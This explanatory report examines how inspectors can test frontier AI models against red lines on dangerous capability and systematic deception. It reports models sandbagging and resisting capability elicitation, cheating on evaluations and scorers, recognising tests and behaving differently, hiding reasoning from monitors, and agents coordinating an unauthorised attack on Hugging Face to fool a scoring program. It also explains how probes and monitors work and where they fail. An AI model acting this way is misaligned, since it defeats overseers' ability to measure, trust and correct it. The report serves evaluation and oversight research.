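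Long tasks are expensive to test properly. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt using a billion tokens would cost $10,000, and five attempts at each of twenty such tasks would cost $1 million. Red lines often concern long projects, such as planning and carrying out a major cyberattack.

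### What if the model is holding back?

More effort from the inspector may not help if a model deliberately underperforms, or if its developer has trained it to. This is called sandbagging. According to *Propensities Please* (2026), the basic difficulty in detecting it is that it must be measured against the model's true capability, which the tester may not know.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well testers could detect sandbagging. One team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test, and three were honest, though some of the honest models had harmless quirks meant to look suspicious. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the first team had trained the models. It could compare the five models with a weaker one that it knew to be honest.

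In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They mistook all three honest models for sandbaggers and declared one of the two actual sandbaggers the only model fit for deployment. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance.

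Training access helped more than the final score suggests. Training either sandbagger on one correct example of a task restored its full performance on that task. The testers caught one sandbagger this way, but they ran out of time to try it on the relevant task for the other, and the researchers confirmed only afterwards that it would have worked. Prompting and reading transcripts mostly misled the testers. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, pointed to the sandbagger that the testers missed in the first phase. But the probes also raised false alarms, and the testers did not trust them enough to act on their results. A later paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), gives some support to that caution, noting that probes vary from model to model and struggle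 to generalise across types of deception.

Training was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it, because it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, in one case by 10 points on a set of science questions. This would be a serious problem for an inspector trying to show that a developer cheated. It matters much less for a capability line, where the inspector needs to know what the model can do, not why it first scored badly. If training on a single example lifts a model over the threshold, anyone with the weights could do the same.

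The inspector must check that the model isn't just copying the example. In the auditing game, most models played noughts and crosses nearly perfectly after seeing one example game, because their opponent always made the same moves.

A bigger obstacle is that somebody has to supply the correct example. Few people could write one for a step in making a biological weapon, and circulating it would be dangerous. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the tester only has to score the model's own attempts and reward the better ones. But Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that it can fail. They built models that held back on biology and coding tasks, and in several experiments reinforcement learning did not recover the hidden skill. In one, the model's accuracy on biology questions fell even though the training rewarded accuracy.

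Training on correct examples quickly recovered the skills in Jang and colleagues' models too. For the coding tasks, examples produced by a smaller model were good enough, so an inspector may be able to use a weaker, trusted model where no expert is available. This would not help with a task that no trusted model can do. Training on other, safer tasks is not a reliable substitute, since Taylor and colleagues found that it recovered almost none of the skill in the model that sandbagged on only one kind of task.

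Automated monitors reliably picked out Jang and colleagues' models but not the models in the auditing game. However, Jang and colleagues' models were easier to catch because they reasoned explicitly about underperforming.

Researchers deliberately built the sandbaggers in both studies, so the results apply best to a dishonest developer. A model that sandbagged on its own might be easier to catch, because it would have to work out when to sandbag, or harder, because it might adapt to the inspector's methods. Taylor and colleagues also had only ten models, counting a practice game, and one team of testers, too few to estimate a detection rate.

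The best methods for finding hidden capabilities all require more than querying the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) presents new ways to bring out hidden capabilities by intervening inside a model, but notes that they require access to the weights, and that ordinary fine-tuning already works for anyone with that access. An inspector with only black-box access has no good way to find a capability that a developer is determined to hide.

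### What changes after the inspector leaves?

Companies know that further training or better tools can make a model more dangerous after it has passed a test, but they don't always explain how they allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for relying on a "safety buffer" without saying which later improvements the buffer covers or how the company forecast them.

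With a closed model, an inspector can at least require another test after a significant change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests triggers for retesting, including changes to training data, training methods, tools and how the developer releases the model. These triggers don't help once the developer has published the weights, because the developer can't see who modifies the model.

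Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could fine-tune it to do, and to set its danger threshold lower than a closed model's. This is notable because Z.AI, which produced their framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. But Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be, and they make it depend on how well society could absorb the harm, which no test of a model can measure.

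OpenAI tried this kind of worst-case testing before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers used the company's own advanced training methods to fine-tune the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model still "did not reach High capability" in either area. High is the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

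This is about as good as a claim of absence gets, because OpenAI is probably better at fine-tuning than most attackers. However, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the accompanying paper, reports that fine-tuning did improve the model, especially in biology, but left it below OpenAI's o3 on average. A model below that level can still be fairly capable, since o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions. The result also reflects the training methods and data of August 2025, and people can still download the same weights and apply newer methods.

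A developer may have a stronger case that a skill is absent if it can explain why the model lacks it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that models resist harmful fine-tuning much better when developers filter dangerous material out of the original training data than when they try to suppress the knowledge later. An inspector could check the filtering by examining the data. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and researchers do not yet know exactly which training material produces which skill.

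### What can the inspector still claim?

An inspector can defend a statement such as "we did not find this capability using these methods and this much effort, as of this date". The statement becomes useful for enforcing a red line when the model's best score is also well below the threshold. This gap, the safety margin, has to cover both any capability the inspector failed to elicit and any that others may add later.

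Suppose a red line forbids models that can reliably carry out hacking tasks that would take a person 40 hours. An inspector with a modest token budget measures a horizon of four hours, which looks safe. But in UK AISI's example, a larger budget raised a model's horizon sixfold. If the inspector allows for that, and for new tools doubling the horizon before the next inspection, the estimate becomes:

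4 hours × 6 × 2 = 48 hours

The inspector can't clear the model. With this budget, a model would pass only if its measured horizon were below about 3.3 hours. With the larger budget, the sixfold allowance would mostly disappear, and a model could pass with a measured horizon of up to 20 hours. A developer whose model is close to the line therefore has a reason to welcome a more thorough inspection.

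The inspector also needs tasks hard enough to measure such a model. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours, the longest in its narrow hacking suite. When a model passes every task, the test can't show how far it is from a 40-hour threshold.

### Can forecasts set the margin?

To choose the allowances in that calculation, inspectors have to predict capabilities that nobody has measured. They might extrapolate from tests that need fewer resources, or from smaller or earlier models.

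Tests with small token budgets are the most promising basis for predicting what a model could do with more tokens, since performance sometimes rises smoothly as the budget grows. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in tokens brought a roughly constant gain, with no sign of levelling off. But some successes appear only above a certain budget. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model that UK AISI tested could succeed with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI is still developing methods to predict results at large budgets from runs with small ones.

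Forecasts based on earlier models have a poor recent record in hacking. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A few months later, the institute's estimate was 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed even that trend. Starting from a one-hour horizon, models would reach 2.8 hours after a year at the first rate and 5.9 hours at the second, so a margin based on the first forecast would have been about half the size needed.

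The token budget also affects the forecast. UK AISI found that progress over the past year looked about 60% faster when it tested models with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar in advanced mathematics, where the two oldest models levelled off early but later ones generally kept improving. An inspector who extrapolated from a smaller or older model could easily mistake that model's limit for a limit on its successors.

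Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict than average performance. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite. A trend in the average may therefore be a poor guide to the specific skill a red line forbids. Inspectors should use forecasts to decide when to test again, not to clear untested models.

Forecasts can also help governments prepare. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous skill found in a closed model today will probably appear in a downloadable model within a year.

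### Making the claim open to challenge

No amount of testing proves that a capability is absent, but an inspector doesn't need that proof if the rule specifies how much effort to put into eliciting the capability. The rule could count a model as over the line if a team of a given size and expertise can make it pass certain tests within a set number of working hours and tokens, using fine-tuning on a set number of examples. Two inspectors could then repeat the same procedure and compare results. A critic who suspected weak elicitation could try to do better within the same limits, and a single success would overturn the clearance.

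The limits should reflect the attacker that the rule is meant to stop. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice already requires testers to match "the capabilities of potential misuse actors". Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to groups with resources comparable to an AI developer's. An inspector with a few weeks and a modest budget might reasonably conclude that ordinary users could not draw a dangerous capability out of a model, but the same evidence would be weak grounds for concluding this about a government with its own data centre.

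Other people can challenge the result only if they know what the inspector did. The international network's guide asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, and to develop their methods on different questions from those used for the final score, because tuning a method too closely to the test can inflate the score. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should also report the model's exact version, the uncertainty in the result and any conflicts of interest. It recommends keeping dangerous test material from the public but sharing it with trusted bodies such as governments. Anyone challenging the result would usually need that material too, along with the right to fine-tune the model.

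To keep a dishonest developer from preparing a model for the test, the inspector can publish the budget but keep the tasks and training examples secret.

For open weights, any challenge has to come before the release, because a later one can't undo the harm even if it succeeds. Tse and colleagues describe a recent release that left time for this. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

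## Can behavioural tests show that a model does not systematically deceive?

An inspector testing a capability looks for the most a model can do, but an inspector checking a red line on deception needs to know what the model usually does, including when nobody is testing it. Deception is also harder to identify, because whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what information the model had and what it could gain from the statement.

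### Which falsehoods count?

Suppose a coding agent reports that a program passed all its checks when it failed two of them. That could happen in at least four ways.

| Kind of falsehood | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent misread the log | It makes the same mistake when nothing depends on the result |
| Role-play | A user asked for a story, and a crooked programmer in it speaks the line | The conversation, in which nobody would take the line as a report |
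| Requested deception | A contractor told the agent to reassure a client | The contractor's instructions |
| Strategic deception | The agent read the log correctly and misreported it to get credit for the work | It reports failures accurately when they cost it nothing |

A red line on systematic deception is mainly aimed at strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to pursue a goal they did not intend it to have. An inspector can't determine the goal from a transcript, but can rerun the task with one thing changed, such as whether failures affect the model's score. If the model hides failures only when they affect its score, it is unlikely that it left them out because it misread a log.

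Excluding requested deception would be awkward, because the red line that the IDAIS scientists drew in Beijing protects regulators as well as a model's designers. If a company told its model to mislead an inspector, a rule that excused every requested lie would allow it.

Even a full transcript may not show whether a false statement in it is a lie or an honest mistake. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, researchers asked models about rules they had just broken. The models called their conduct wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. The institute therefore uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

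### How much deception is systematic?

If one lie were enough for a violation, probably no model would pass. A workable rule needs a maximum rate, a set of situations in which to measure it, and something to compare the result with. The measured rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each *p* is the share of runs in which the model deceives in one kind of situation, and each *w* is the weight the tester gives that situation. The weights add up to 1.

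Whether a model passes a behavioural test can depend on how often each situation appears in the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, in 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When agents had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Among those that saw a teammate get away with a cheat, 94% did the same. Suppose a rule sets the limit at 50%. If agents see no teammates' work in nine-tenths of the test runs and see a successful cheat in the rest, the overall rate is 0.9 × 33% + 0.1 × 94%, or about 39%, and the models pass. If the proportions are reversed, the rate is about 88% and they fail.

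The instructions in a prompt also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four models cheated more under a prompt meant to prevent it. Under a 10% limit, the average model would pass or fail depending on the prompt.

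Testers can also measure cheating differently. NIST, the American standards institute, found it in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Kouremetis later found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The two audits used different models, methods of detecting cheating and denominators, so their figures conflict less than they seem to. NIST warns that its numbers are a measure of what its tool detected "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

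Automated testers add a further complication because, when a model refuses or remarks that it is in a test, they can back up and try a different approach in a new branch of the conversation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for any branch, for the last branch, and as an average over branches. If a model lies in only one of four branches and that branch isn't the last, its deception score is 100% on the first measure, 0% on the second and 25% on the third.

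To establish deception, the most useful comparison is between a model's behaviour and its own behaviour in a situation where lying brings no advantage. An inspector could also compare the model with its rivals, its predecessor or a fixed limit.

### What have the tests found?

UK AISI's study asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within stated rules. An automated monitor looked for actions that broke the rules, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the machine that ran the test. Every model tried to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives 67 attempts in 475 runs (14.1%) for GPT-5.4, the worst of the five, and 60 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. GPT-5.4's rate probably does differ from Claude Mythos Preview's, though the gap between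 the two GPT models could easily be chance. All the rates are lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks, including one on reward hacking that covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, 62.8%, that the scenarios span 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

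If that means five runs of each scenario, a model's score rests on about 125 runs, and 0.8% is a single cheat. If the runs are independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of around 4%. Faisal quotes a similarly wide interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1% but whose true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. The benchmark can therefore separate Astra from Gemini 3.8 Flash with great confidence but can't reliably rank the models near the top.

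It also measures cheating rather than deception. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. The agent overreached, but its silence may or may not have been an attempt to hide the deletion. So Gemini 3.8 Flash did not necessarily lie in most of its runs. Astra's score does not show that it is honest either, because an agent could do every task properly and still mislead users about how sure it is of the results.

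Cheating is still a reasonable warning sign, because when an agent tampers with a scorer, the people who rely on the score come to believe something false. Faisal also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's collection of cases, provides more direct evidence of deception. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. These cases show that agents do deceive people, but not how often, because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident.

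Testers may also misjudge what they see. Souly and colleagues used a language model to flag possible sabotage, and when people checked a sample of the flagged runs, every one was a false alarm. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a human or AI judge. A tester could adapt this to detect lying by giving the agent a fact and checking whether it later reports the opposite. This would work for simple false statements, but detecting a misleading selection of true ones would still require a judge.

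### What if the model recognises the test?

OpenAI and Apollo Research have tried to train models not to scheme, which means pursuing an unintended goal while hiding it from the people in charge. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that this training made covert behaviour less common in tests but also increased the models' situational awareness, which includes recognising a test. Covert behaviour might therefore have become less common partly because the models recognised tests more often.

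Suppose a model never acts covertly in runs it recognises as tests, but does so in 10% of all other runs. If it recognises 20% of tests, the inspector sees covert action in 8% of test runs. If training raises recognition to 80%, the inspector sees it in only 2%, a fourfold drop, even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

An increase that large is realistic. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

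Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The model may break rules because it has concluded that a simulation has no real consequences, or it may exploit the test directly. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

A model can behave differently in tests and in real use without being conscious of anything. Its behaviour only has to depend on features that distinguish the two, such as an oddly convenient tool or a user who never makes typing errors.

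The simplest way to measure test recognition is to count how often a model mentions being tested. In Souly and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did in 17.1%. *The Evaluation Differential* gives about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in another test. The lower figures may not mean that the newer models recognise tests less often, because the tests differ and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

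Li and colleagues instead asked models directly about 746 records they had assembled of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered several questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to need the output or was measuring performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers summarised the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. AUROC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect detector.

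The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model tested (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored highest. Those models are several releases old by December 2026, so current models can probably recognise tests at least as well.

These figures also depend on the method. All the models rated Claude's sessions as more lifelike than GPT's or Gemini's, and the choice of sessions could change the ranking. A set of questions that worked well for one model could also be nearly useless for another. More fundamentally, Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly. A model that sandbagged by hiding its ability to recognise tests would get a low score. Examining a model's internal activity could provide a check, but that needs white-box access.

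### Can testers make a test look like real use?

Souly and colleagues made the most thorough attempt. They tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. To make the simulated workplace convincing, they copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They also summarised tasks from records of their own staff's use of Claude Code and had the models do similar ones.

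On these ordinary tasks, when models were shown a real session and a simulated one side by side, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models judged the session more test-like than real sessions.

It is difficult to stop models from suspecting a test because the situations that matter most are rare in real use. A model that suddenly finds itself able to disable its own monitoring has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the tools are. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might have the same suspicion if the situation arose in real use. The test would then still predict its conduct, but only while such situations are about equally common in tests and in real use. As companies give models more responsibility, the suspicion may become less reasonable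 and fade.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use computing power to make simulated tests more realistic. At each step, the testing program drafts several possible actions, asks a copy of the model under test how to make them more realistic, and continues with the most realistic one. In coding tests, the model is also given the kind of software it would have in real use. The paper found that using extra computing power to improve realism compared favourably with using it to run more test attempts. One weakness is that the method relies on advice from a copy of the model under test. If the model were trying to mislead its testers, that advice might be misleading too.

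Testers can also start from real conversations. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last reply from a real exchange and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this, replacing up to nine messages, but models' judgements of whether an exchange was real still depended on which model had produced the original. The method is harder to apply to agents, because once an agent does something new, the tester has to simulate how the world responds. An outside inspector would also need customers' conversations, but even the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators exclude sensitive customer data.

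### What do 3,000 clean runs prove?

Suppose an inspector solves all these problems, runs 3,000 realistic tests and finds no deception. If the model deceives in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, the inspector can exclude any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a simple approximation for the highest rate that remains possible:

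p ≈ 3/n

If an inspector runs 3,000 tests and finds no deception, the model could still deceive in up to about 0.1% of runs, at 95% confidence. If people use the model ten million times a day, that could mean up to 10,000 deceptive runs daily. To lower this limit to one a day, the inspector would need about 30 million tests with no deception.

This is the best case. The bound gets weaker if the tests are less than ideal, as the following examples show.

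| What is true of the 3,000 clean runs | Highest deception rate not excluded | Possible cases among ten million daily runs |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent and match real use, and graders catch every lie | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Graders catch only half the lies | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| The model recognises 80% of them as tests and behaves well in those | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| They are 100 repeats of 30 scenarios, and the scenario decides whether the model lies | 9.5% | 950,000 |
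| The model lies only when it is certain that nobody is testing it, and the tests never make it certain | No limit | No limit |

The row with 30 scenarios is probably the most relevant in practice. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently the model behaves in it, but only new scenarios can reveal new triggers. An inspector with a fixed budget would usually learn more from running 3,000 different scenarios once each than from running the same 30 scenarios 100 times each, though realistic scenarios take much more work to write than to repeat.

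The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but Vaid's agents copied one another. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If deception spreads the same way, testing agents alone could greatly underestimate how often they deceive when they can read one another's work.

### What could an inspector establish?

Behavioural tests are best at proving violations. If a rule allowed cheating in at most 5% of runs, a model exactly at the limit would cheat about 24 times in 475 runs. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat 67 times, far more than chance could explain, so any dispute would be about whether the test was fair.

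The developer might reply that the model misbehaved only because it knew it was in a simulation. Sometimes the facts rule that out, and an attack on a real computer has real consequences whatever the agent believes about its situation. UK AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model tried to break into the institute's own testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service on the open internet. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, published by Stokel-Walker in August, describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

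Tests can also rank models that differ widely, and show whether a new version is better or worse than the last. The inspector should measure how often each model recognises a test as well as how often it deceives, because the model with the lower deception score may just be better at spotting tests. The inspector also has to repeat the tests after each round of training. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how a small amount of contaminated training data can make a model dishonest well beyond the subject of that data.

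The inspector can't certify that a model doesn't systematically deceive. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure, TRACE, that ends in a restricted claim about what the evidence supports instead of a score. For Souly and colleagues' study, such a claim might be that four models committed no confirmed sabotage in a limited set of simulated research tasks, and that at least two of them could often tell those tasks from real work. The researchers call their results "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage in the early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They add that a model with this tendency might act only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, or wait for some other trigger. Running the same scenarios more times would not rule out either possibility.

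## Can records, written reasoning or a model's internals reveal deception that tests miss?

An inspector might expose a deceptive model that behaves well in every test by examining four other sources of evidence: its written reasoning, its internal activity, its training records and the logs of its ordinary work. None of these requires the inspector to set up a situation in which the model might lie.

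### The model's written reasoning

A chain of thought can show a model's motive, which a record of actions usually lacks. If a coding agent wrote that admitting two failed checks would lose it points, and then misreported them, an inspector could rule out the possibility that it had misread the log. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could weaken it.

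An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores this kind of evidence by multiplying two rates:

score = share of misbehaving runs flagged × share of innocent runs cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of violators and clears 90% of innocent runs scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. An inspector would want to see the two rates separately. A monitor that catches 90% of violators and clears 60% of innocent runs scores the same as one that catches 60% and clears 90%, but the first raises many false alarms and the second misses many violations.

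In March 2026, OpenAI found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But at the end of the year, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They can do more without writing it down, and some kinds of training make them better at controlling what they write. In December, UK AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

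These results don't show that models routinely disguise their reasoning. The institute told models to leave things out, and it has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. Models also still struggled to leave things out when the reasoning was very long. But the decline also appears in a product. OpenAI's own report on its Astra model, quoted in the commentary *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, found less incriminating information in the model's reasoning than in that of earlier models.

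An incriminating chain of thought is therefore still strong evidence of deception, but an innocent one is weaker evidence of honesty with each generation of models. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that checking the reasoning can fail when it is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Inspectors need the reasoning most in these cases, because the actions alone may not look suspicious.

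### What a probe can detect

With white-box access, an inspector can look for signs of deception that the model doesn't put into words. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Each *a* is an activation, and each *w* is a weight that researchers fit using examples of honest and deceptive answers. The probe flags an answer if its score is above a chosen threshold.

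Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tested whether a probe of a model's internals could detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged the method too weak to be a robust defence.

When deception is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most of the probe's flags wrong. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and an inspector runs the probe on 100,000 answers. At the lower catch rate, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so about 9% of the flags are correct. The inspector could use the flags to choose which transcripts to read, but not as grounds for an accusation.

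A probe also learns from examples that researchers can produce, often by instructing a model to lie. A model that deceives without being instructed to may have different internal activity.

An inspector can search more broadly with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of features. Many of these correspond to a recognisable idea, such as flattery or a programming error. The inspector can see which features are active when the model answers a question, without deciding in advance what to look for. Someone still has to interpret the features, and an active "deception" feature may mean only that the model is reading about deception.

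Companies may not be ready to fall back on such methods. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising substitute for reading the chain of thought, although it is investing in several alternatives.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a motive that a model was concealing (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained a model to exploit invented biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned about the biases from documents the researchers had written, and practised exploiting some of them. It then exploited others it had only read about, which suggests that it had picked up a general aim. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

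Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, without knowing how it had been trained.

| Teams | Access | Found the hidden objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Queries only | No |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective. The result is encouraging for inspectors with deep access, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The data may also have been unusually revealing, because some documents described the biases outright. If a model acquired a bad objective through training that rewarded it for bad behavior, the data would contain no such description.

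Later researchers have used AI agents for the investigation, which the agents can repeat many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025) had an agent investigate the same model. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models that had learned the behaviour from written documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from examples, so the 2025 success probably overstates how well the same methods would work elsewhere. The benchmark also showed that a tool can do well when researchers test it alone but fail to help the agent that uses it. An inspector should therefore ask how often the whole investigation succeeds,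 not just how accurate each tool is.

In all these experiments, the results can be checked against a known answer. In a real inspection, nobody knows whether the model has a hidden objective, so a team that finds nothing can't tell whether the model has none or the search failed.

### What did training reward?

Training records can show whether training gave a model an incentive to deceive. They include the tasks the model attempted, the programs or people that graded it, the scores it received and the checkpoints saved along the way. An inspector could sample the tasks and check whether a dishonest answer would have scored better than an honest one. If graders gave full marks to agents that falsely reported success, the records would reveal a cause of deception even if the finished model passed every test.

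The incentive can also be more general. A July 2026 paper listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* examined whether models are becoming better aligned or just better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. It found that reinforcement learning of the kind companies use in production increases this reward-seeking. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that as such training went on, models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions. Such a model behaves well when it expects to be graded but may not otherwise, and tests of the finished model can easily miss the difference.

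Developers can make such mistakes without noticing. OpenAI discovered that some of its training had accidentally graded models' chains of thought, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. An outside reviewer at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, thought the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused (*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*). According to the review, OpenAI also built a system to detect such grading automatically and used it to scan earlier training runs.

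An outsider could repeat a scan like that with fairly little effort, but it looks only for a known fault, the grading of reasoning during training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes other ways training can spoil the reasoning, which the scan would not find. These include badly chosen rewards and the fact that the same model writes both the reasoning and the rewarded answer. Records of what training rewarded also don't establish what the model learned, so a bad incentive justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a violation.

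### What did the logs of the Hugging Face attack show?

The best public example of evidence from logs is the investigation that followed July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. Two investigators were METR staff and the third came from Redwood Research. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

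The investigators had two main sets of records: more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, with the raw chains of thought. They established a good deal by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

- Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
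- All or nearly all of the attacking agents were instances of two models. About 95% were a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The agents mainly wanted to learn how the program scoring their hacking test worked, so that they could fool it. Stealing answers seems to have been less important to them.
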